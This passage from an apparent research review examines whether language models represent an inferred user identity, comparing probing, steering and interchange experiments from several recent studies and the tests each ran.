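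Partial and approximate abstractions involve a trade-off between accuracy and content. A causal model with no internal structure is trivially faithful, because an interchange can't contradict it. Pîslar and colleagues therefore measure the strength of a hypothesis as well, defined as the number of examples it explains with internal structure at a given level of faithfulness. In experiments with GPT-2 small on arithmetic and logic, combined causal models gave stronger hypotheses at every level of faithfulness.

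Researchers could report the same trade-off for a user variable. For example, a model with U might have an IIA of 80% on all conversations, 95% on a subset of 60%, and 99% on a subset of 30%. These three figures together would describe the result better than any one alone.

Combining models can also replace the hypothesis with its rival, a model with separate cues. For example, the best combination may fit very well but use one variable when the text states an age and another when it contains only slang. The informative pairs have a stated age in one conversation and only slang in the other. If interchanges succeed within each kind of cue but fail between them, the network has two variables, or at least stores the user's age in two different forms. Li and colleagues took the same pattern in the logic task as a sign that their high-level model lacked a variable.

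### Representations that change during a conversation

The length and content of a conversation can also limit where an abstraction holds. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how Gemma 3 27B represents whether a statement is factual. They gave the model yes-or-no questions, each paired with both answers, and trained a linear classifier on the activations at the answer to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The training data included conversations in which the user had asked for the opposite of the true answer, so the classifier couldn't rely on detecting the answer the model was expected to give.

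They then replayed a conversation in which a chatbot talks about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The classifier still worked for general questions about science, but its results reversed for questions about chakras, where it classified false answers as factual. The model's own accuracy on the chakra questions also fell, from 77.8% to 0%, while its accuracy on general questions fell only from 99.0% to 95.0%.

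Length alone doesn't explain the reversal. When the model played both sides of an argument about whether it was conscious, the representation switched back and forth with the role. Science fiction stories had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the representation adapts to the role the model is playing.

Lampinen and colleagues also steered the model along a direction fitted at the token just before the answer. Without an earlier conversation, this made the model more likely to answer "yes" to questions about chakras. After the chakra conversation, the same steering made it more likely to answer "no". In a conversation about consciousness, the effect stayed roughly the same throughout. They tested only a few conversations and did not identify the mechanism. They fitted the steering directions at a different token than the classifier, so the steering doesn't test whether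 the representation in the first experiment affects the answers.

This means researchers can't assume that a direction keeps its meaning, though it doesn't show that a chatbot's representation of its user changes in the same way. Suppose a site holds +1 for a child and −1 for an adult in short conversations and the reverse in long ones, and later layers use the value accordingly. Separate studies of short and long conversations would each find an IIA of 100%, but steering with the direction from the short conversations would have the opposite effect in the long ones.

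Interchanges between short and long conversations would reveal the reversal. Copying the +1 of a child from a short conversation into a long one would make the chatbot answer as if the user were an adult. Every such interchange would fail, even if both users were children. A site with no effect would fail only on the informative pairs, so the uninformative pairs help to identify the reversal.

Researchers could repair the high-level model by adding a variable for the state of the conversation, which determines how to translate the site. But they would have to specify this variable in advance and test it on new conversations. If they instead choose a separate translation for each conversation where the model fails, they can adjust the map to fit any failure.

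Evidence from probes is also harder to interpret if a direction can change its meaning during a conversation. When Neplenbroek and colleagues' Gemma probe predicted a stereotyped identity instead of the stated one, the model may have changed its estimate of the user, or the direction may have changed its meaning. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could copy the site's activations from late in the conversation to an early point and check which identity the answer suits.

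Tests on single questions can therefore establish a user variable only for single questions. To extend the claim to conversations, researchers need base and source inputs from early and late in conversations, in every combination. They should also vary the role the chatbot plays. Lampinen and colleagues found that adding one exchange, in which the model criticised its earlier answers, partly reversed the change caused by the chakra conversation.

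### When exclusions make a claim empty

A claim can reasonably exclude cases where an abstraction fails if those cases can be identified without testing the abstraction. Beckers and colleagues point out that an abstraction is often useful precisely because it ignores rare cases. For example, scientists may apply the ideal gas law only to gases in equilibrium, and they can check for equilibrium without first checking whether the gas obeys the law. Similarly, a claim can be restricted to English conversations of up to three messages, because anyone can apply that restriction before running an interchange. But if the claim covered only conversations on which the interchange succeeds, no result could contradict it.

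A search for a group of conversations whose interchanges all succeed can find one by chance. Suppose each interchange among 1,000 conversations succeeds at random half of the time. Two conversations connect with a probability of 25%, and the largest perfect group will usually contain eight or nine conversations. A group that small means nothing, even though its IIA is 100%. Li and colleagues' classifier guards against this because it has to predict where interchanges will succeed among new inputs. Researchers can make a testable claim with such a classifier even if they can't describe the boundary in words.

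Excluding conversations before the search, such as those where the chatbot doesn't adapt to the intended user, also affects what can be concluded from a high IIA. Suppose researchers write 100 conversations with children for each of four cues, and the chatbot adapts to 95 with a stated age, 60 with a mention of a teacher, 40 with slang and 5 with only a first name. Of the 200 that remain, nearly half contain a stated age and only 2.5% rely on a name. A high IIA would then be almost no evidence about how the chatbot handles names. Researchers should therefore report how many conversations they excluded for each kind of cue.

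How much a restriction weakens the claim depends on which conversations it excludes. If the abstraction holds only in short English conversations, the claim is narrower but still about a user variable, because those conversations can contain several kinds of cue and the network may combine them into one estimate of the user. If the abstraction holds only when the cue is a stated age, tests on the remaining conversations can't distinguish an estimate of the user from a record of what the user wrote.

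## What experiments that edit the inferred user have shown

Several research groups have edited what a language model infers about its user and measured the effect. Most used steering or ablation, so their results cover only parts of the test for a user variable. The edits often change the output, but none of these studies directly measured whether cues in the base conversation still influence the answer once researchers have set the user variable.

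### A user vector that researchers can read and write

Holmov and colleagues use a model's own answers about its user to train a compact representation, the user vector. They call the method belief self-distillation. Their data contained about 58,000 conversations, roughly 27,000 from real chatbot use and 31,000 consisting of adversarial prompts, which try to get past a model's safeguards. The method has four steps:

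1. They ask the model multiple-choice questions about the user of a conversation, covering 13 attributes such as gender, income and emotional state, and record the probability of each option. They use four question templates, rotate the options so that every value appears at every letter, and average the results.

2. They run the model on the conversation without a question and take the activations h at the last token of one layer. A trained matrix A, the read map, compresses these 4,096 numbers into a user vector v of 128 numbers.

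3. They give a second copy of the model, the student, a question about the user but not the conversation. A second trained matrix B, the write map, converts v back into 4,096 numbers, which they add to the student's activations.

4. They adjust A and B to bring the student's answers close to those the model gave when it had the conversation. The weights of both copies stay fixed.

```
v     = A h(conversation)
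h_new = h(question alone) + B v
loss  = KL( beliefs with the conversation || student's beliefs )
```

The student gets all its information about the conversation from v, so v must contain whatever the student needs to answer. Probes trained on v predicted the model's most probable belief almost as well as probes trained on h. For Llama-3.1-8B, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that here counts every value of an attribute equally) was 0.67 for v and 0.70 for h, compared with 0.32 for random vectors.

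To change a belief from "male" to "female", the researchers took the average v for each group, subtracted one from the other and added the difference through B. They tested 86 changes of this kind on 50 items each, tried several strengths and reported the best. The table gives the share of the model's answers about the user that flipped:

| Model | User vector | Difference in raw activations | Random vector |
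|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The write map accounts for part of the advantage. With v unchanged, the trained matrix B did better than a random matrix of the same kind on 85 of the 86 changes in Llama, 62 in Qwen and 71 in OLMo.

The comparison with raw activations favours B, because training fitted B to multiple-choice questions about the user and the test used the same kind of question. Steering with raw activations had no such training. The 78% therefore shows that researchers can control what the model answers when they ask it about its user, but the model might use a different state when it recommends a film. Holmov and colleagues give only individual examples of edited stories and film recommendations. Their only systematic evidence on other behaviour concerns refusals, which depend partly on the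 intent the model infers in its user.

They also looked for a common structure across models by fitting a rotation that maps user vectors from one model to another. They tested it on conversations where the two models had inferred different users. The second model's probe decoded the first model's inferred user from the rotated vector in 53% to 54% of cases, compared with 30% for a random rotation. This suggests that the models' representations of users are arranged similarly, but the test compares only probe outputs, not the models' behavior.

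### Why the student's success doesn't show screening off

The student agreed with the original model well above chance without seeing the conversation, so the user vector is at least partly sufficient to produce the model's beliefs. This result does not test whether the user variable screens off the cues, because that depends on what the cues do when the user variable is also present, and the student's input contains no cues.

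The chatbot in the earlier example uses a child's vocabulary if either the user variable is "child" or the text states a child's age. If researchers set the variable on a question with no prior conversation, they would appear to have perfect control over the vocabulary. They would see the stated age bypass the variable only if they wrote in "adult" after "I'm eight", and the student's training never covers that case. A strong steering edit could also hide the bypass by outweighing the stated age.

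Researchers could use the user vector in an interchange by adding the difference between the source's vector and the base's. To set the variable properly, they would need to get the source's vector back when they read the edited activations:

```
h_new   = h_b + B (A h_s − A h_b)
A h_new = A h_b + A B (A h_s − A h_b)
```

The second line equals A h_s if multiplying by AB leaves the difference unchanged. Holmov and colleagues require the columns of B to be orthonormal but put no such constraint on A, so multiplying by AB may change the difference. DAS avoids the problem by reading and writing with the same rotation.

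The 13 attributes have 44 possible values, but only 31 of the 44 probabilities can vary independently because those for each attribute sum to 1. A vector of 128 numbers therefore has room for other content, such as the topic of the conversation, and the training objective doesn't penalise including it. Interchanging the whole vector might then carry over part of the request.

### The difference between a cued and a neutral conversation

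In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) start with film recommendations. GPT-4o wrote matched conversations for 50 scenarios. In one version, each of five user messages contained a cue, such as a cultural reference or a hobby, that implied a race, gender or age group without naming it. The other version covered the same topics but used neutral phrases in place of the cues. Both ended with the same request for five films. The researchers tested cues for nine groups on five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

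The experiments measured how much the plots of the recommended films changed and what share of the films GPT-4o associated with the implied group. Cues implying a Black user or a child changed the recommendations in all five models, while cues implying a White user changed them in none.

Inside the network, they subtracted the activations at the last token of the neutral conversation from those of the cued one:

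```
ΔA = h(cued) − h(neutral)
```

Across the 50 scenarios, the size of this contrast correlated with the change in the recommendations. The highest correlation, 0.87, was in Llama-3-8B for cues implying an Asian user. For cues implying a child, the correlation with the change in plots ranged from 0.39 to 0.71 across the models.

To choose the layers, Yan and colleagues copied the last-token activations from the cued conversation into the neutral one and measured how far the next-word probabilities shifted towards those of the cued run. This has the form of an interchange, but copying all the last-token activations also copies any information about the film the network is about to recommend. They used the results only to rank layers, so they report no success rate for setting the inferred user.

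The contrast ΔA contains every difference that the cues make at that token, which could include an estimate of the user, the topic of the cues and a plan for the answer. The network computes the start of its film list from these activations, so a large difference there should go with a different list whether or not the network has a user variable. The same correlation would appear if a mention of Kwanzaa led directly to films about Black culture. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't separate continuing a cue's topic directly from using a more abstract demographic representation, and they don't claim that the model infers the user's identity.

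Their experiments with two kinds of cue give a better idea of what ΔA contains. They combined, for example, race cues with gender cues and tried to reconstruct the mixed contrast from the separate ones:

```
ΔA_mixed ≈ α ΔA_race + β ΔA_gender
```

The fit score is 1 minus the relative length of the part left over. It averaged 0.646 with contrasts from the same scenario, but only 0.095 with contrasts from another scenario with the same two groups. If ΔA consisted mainly of a user variable, any two conversations implying an Asian woman should have produced nearly the same contrast. Instead, most of ΔA is specific to the conversation. A fit of 0.095 still corresponds to roughly 18% of the squared length, so the common part isn't negligible and could contain a user variable.

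In the three models for which Yan and colleagues calculated this, the mixed cues changed the recommendations by 28% to 38% less than the sum of the separate changes. Neither explanation of personalisation predicts exact addition, so the shortfall doesn't favour one over the other. Some of the shortfall may also come from the measure. Suppose any rewording changes the recommended films by 0.10 and each kind of cue adds another 0.10. The separate changes are then 0.20 each, or 0.40 in total, but the mixed conversation changes the films by 0.30, a shortfall of 25% without any interaction between the cues. When Yan and colleagues counted the films associated with the first attribute of each pair, the average departure from addition was only −0.0007.

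If a network combines its evidence into one estimate, strong evidence should reduce the influence of weak evidence. Fuentes and Mueller found this pattern in two of three models. When they added a relevant occupation to the prompt, the expertise score typically varied less between demographic groups in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, but often varied more in Gemma-2-9B.

### Changing one attribute and leaving the others alone

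If a high-level model has separate variables for gender and income, researchers should be able to change one without changing the other. Holmov and colleagues' edits often fail this test. In Llama, an edit aimed at one attribute flipped 37% of the answers about the other 12, or between four and five on average. Some of these changes may be legitimate, because a language model could treat a low income as evidence about education. The high-level model would then need an arrow between income and education, and a prediction of how much changing one should change the other.

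Four of the attributes have similar steering directions in the models: the user's intent, trust in AI, tolerance of AI errors and style of interaction. The mean cosine similarity between these directions was 0.91, which corresponds to an angle of about 24 degrees. Holmov and colleagues conclude that the models represent all four attributes along a single direction. If so, a high-level model that treats them as separate variables is wrong, even if probes can predict each one accurately.

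The data may have contributed to this result. More than half of the conversations were adversarial prompts, in which the model may infer bad intent, hostility and distrust together. If it rarely infers hostility without bad intent, the averages for these two attributes will point in similar directions even if the network can represent them separately. Conversations in which a rude user asks for a cake recipe would help to show whether it can.

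Yan and colleagues tested separability by removing one attribute from conversations with two kinds of cue. They averaged ΔA over many conversations, which cancels much of what is specific to each one, and took out the part in common with the other attribute. With d as the resulting direction, scaled to length 1, the edit is:

```
h_new = h − α (d · h) d
```

The experiment tested three models on three pairs of attributes, targeting each attribute in a pair in turn, for a total of 18 settings. The share of films associated with the target attribute fell significantly in seven settings, and in three of those the share associated with the other attribute didn't change. In Mistral-7B, removing the gender direction lowered the share of gender-associated films by 0.169, or about 0.8 of a film in a list of five, while the race-associated share rose by only 0.004. In Qwen3-8B, removing the race direction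 lowered the race-associated share by 0.130 but also lowered the age-associated share by 0.104.

These figures come from the most effective strength in each setting, which went up to α = 5. Setting α = 1 removes the component exactly, while α = 5 reverses it and makes it four times as large, which is closer to strong steering than to removal. At α = 1, the gender-associated share in Mistral fell by only 0.009, which was not significant, so the clearest example of selectivity depends on pushing the component well past zero. For race in Qwen, the fall at α = 1 was 0.059, which was significant.

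### Stated and implied attributes

A user variable should have the same effect whether the user states an attribute or only implies it. Weeber and colleagues found that models behave differently in response to these two kinds of cue. In *Demographic Probing of Large Language Models Lacks Construct Validity*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) likewise question the common practice of treating a single cue, such as a name or a dialect, as interchangeable with others for the same group.

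Holmov and colleagues compared how models represent stated and implied user attributes. They put a statement such as "I don't have much money" before an unrelated task and trained probes on the resulting activations. In Llama, these probes scored 0.99 on new tasks with the same kinds of statement, but only 0.43 on natural conversations, where chance is about 0.34. The other two models showed similar drops. The researchers conclude that artificial cues can produce representations that differ substantially from those in natural conversation.

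This failure may have a simpler cause. The researchers used only four fixed wordings for each value of an attribute, and they tested the probe on new tasks with the same wordings. A probe could reach 0.99 by recognising those sentences, as in Garg's reanalysis of earlier probes. It would then fail on natural conversations even if the network had a single user variable.

The opposite transfer is more informative. Probes trained on the beliefs that Llama formed in natural conversations scored 0.70 on new natural conversations and 0.72 on stated attributes. A direction fitted to implied attributes therefore also detected stated ones, as expected if both set the same variable. Transfer was weaker in Qwen, where the scores were 0.72 and 0.58. These experiments show that researchers can read both kinds of cue with the same probe, but since none of them edited the network, they don't show whether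 the network uses both kinds in the same way.

Yan and colleagues provide some causal evidence. They derived new directions from conversations that stated the user's group, then removed those directions from conversations that only implied it. Removing them moved the recommendations significantly away from those typical of the target group in all nine combinations of model and attribute pair. The size of the effect varied. When Mistral received both race and gender cues, removing the race direction derived from stated groups moved the recommendations by 0.152, compared with 0.226 for the direction derived from implied groups. With race and age cues, the figures were 0.022 and 0.154.

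So stated and implied race have something in common in Mistral, but how much it matters depends on the other cues in the conversation. These results also come from the edit strength that worked best in each case. At high strengths, random edits of the same size changed the recommendations too.

### Predicting how the model will treat its user

In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) at Transluce, an AI research organisation, infer a model's beliefs about its user from its responses to ordinary requests, rather than by asking it directly. If a user asks about renewing a driving licence and the model sends them to an office in Tokyo, its revealed belief is that the user lives in Japan. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, reads the response and classifies the assumption behind it.

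Choi and colleagues then trained a decoder to read these beliefs from the activations of Llama-3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The decoder, which follows the design introduced in *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024), is a second language model that receives activations and answers questions about them in ordinary language. Its training set covered 74 attributes and left out six others, including gender and age group.

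On real conversations, the decoder matched the user's self-reported gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the researchers asked the chatbot directly. It matched the chatbot's revealed belief 73% of the time. The 73% figure matters more for a user variable, because the variable represents what the chatbot infers about the user.

Because the decoder is also a language model, it might work out the user's gender itself from traces of words such as "mother of two children". Choi and colleagues guard against this by editing the activations until the decoder's answer changes, then checking whether the chatbot's behaviour changes in the same way. A decoder that read one middle layer was often good enough for reading beliefs, but reliable steering required one that read all layers at once. This may be because information about the user reaches the answer through several layers, so editing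 one layer leaves the information in the others intact.

They also used edits that came from circuit tracing, a way of identifying the internal components through which a network produces an output. The decoder's training didn't include such edits. The test compares two quantities after each one:

```
belief revealed by the edited model's behaviour = decoder's reading of the edited activations
```

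Choi and colleagues report that the decoder also predicted the behavioural effects of these edits. This is a better check than steering with the decoder, which can find activations that the decoder misreads or that push the network into an unusual state. If the decoder only detected leftover words, there would be no obvious reason for its output to track an edit to the network's later computations. But the match doesn't show that the cues influence behaviour only through the state that the decoder reads.

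The choice of conversations also limits the result. Choi and colleagues often kept only conversations in which the model's responses to different requests agreed, or in which its behaviour matched the intended attribute. This filter removes conversations where two responses imply different users, which are the ones most likely to count against a single user variable. For the real conversations, they could find suitable requests only for gender and only in the smaller model. When they asked for a story about the user, the Llama models almost always made the main character female, so the revealed belief depended more on the request than on the user.

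Choi and colleagues aim to predict behaviour reliably. They accept that their tests don't identify a unique representation, and that a "true" one may not be well defined. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) later trained assistants to predict a model's behaviour from its activations.

### Information that a model holds but barely uses

Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, shows that a model can represent something without that representation having much effect. The study used simulated survey respondents rather than users. Mistral-7B was given a description of a person, such as someone Asian and Hindu, and predicted how that person would answer opinion questions. Robbani compared the predictions for 169 such groups with real answers from a Pew survey panel in the United States.

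The model's activations tended to be similar for groups with similar opinions. This was clearest in individual attention heads, the parallel units that carry out attention within a layer. The correlation between distances in the activations and real differences in opinion reached 0.63, after correcting for picking the best head. A probe on one head gave predictions that were 21% to 31% closer to the survey than the model's own answers were.

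The answers hardly depended on the group. Replacing the entire identity in the prompt moved the predictions towards the new group's real answers by only about 0.004 on average, while the total prediction error was about 0.37. An edit inside the network can't be expected to have a much larger effect than replacing the identity in the text. Researchers testing for a user variable should also measure the total effect of the cues first, because if children and adults get nearly the same answers, there are no informative pairs.

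Robbani also copied activations from one persona to another at the token that states the identity, replacing all 32 heads of a layer at once. At a layer chosen in advance, this had a clear effect only for groups defined by race and political ideology, where it recovered 42% of the effect of replacing the whole identity. The model's internal arrangement of these groups was among the worst matches to the survey. For groups defined by age and party, where the match was best, no effect remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. A probe's success is therefore a poor guide to where an edit will work.

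Some of the failures have other possible explanations. Robbani edited one layer at a time, and other layers may hold copies of the same information. Robbani also measured success by movement towards the group's real opinions, so if the model has a mistaken picture of a group, an edit could transfer that picture perfectly and still count as a failure. A persona that a model imitates may also work differently from its estimate of the person it is answering. The same limitation applies to Shan and Mueller's ablations, which involved names and professions rather than users.

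### The studies and the tests they ran

None of these studies runs an interchange on a user attribute and scores each result against the answer a high-level model predicts. Yan and colleagues' layer search and Robbani's edits to personas come closest. Yan and colleagues' conversations would be a good starting point, because each scenario exists in neutral, implied and stated versions. Researchers could copy the activations in a chosen subspace from a conversation that states the user is a child into one whose cues imply an adult, and check whether the recommended films suit a child. Swapping the child and the adult would show whether the child's cues still influence the recommendations after the edit.

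The experiments edited only models with publicly available weights and at most 70 billion parameters. Outside researchers can't edit Claude's activations, so Zhong and colleagues studied its response to different users by changing the text. They note that some models can recognise certain authors from writing style alone.

In the table, "reading only" means that researchers tested a probe or decoder on the new cues but did not test the effect of an edit. The request column shows whether they checked that the edit left the request unchanged. The table includes Chen and colleagues' steering experiments for comparison.

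| Study | Effect on output | Same effect from different cues | No residual effect of base cues | Request preserved | Several outputs | Held-out cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | Partly: compared edits with a stated attribute | Not run | Not run | Yes | Reading only |
| Fuentes and Mueller | Yes | Not run | Not run | Not run | Reading level and hiring | Reading only |
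| Holmov and colleagues | Yes, mainly on answers about the user | Not run | Not run | Not run; 37% of answers on other user attributes changed | Few measured systematically | Reading only, with mixed results |
| Yan and colleagues | Yes, often at high strength | Effects of unequal size | Not run | Not run; other attribute unchanged in three of seven successful edits | Films only | Partly: directions from stated groups, tested on implied ones |
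| Choi and colleagues | Yes | Not run | Not run | Not run | Yes, after filtering for agreement | Reading only |
| Robbani (personas, not users) | Small | Not run | Indirect: one layer recovered 42% of the full effect in the clearest case | Not run | Survey questions only | Reading only |
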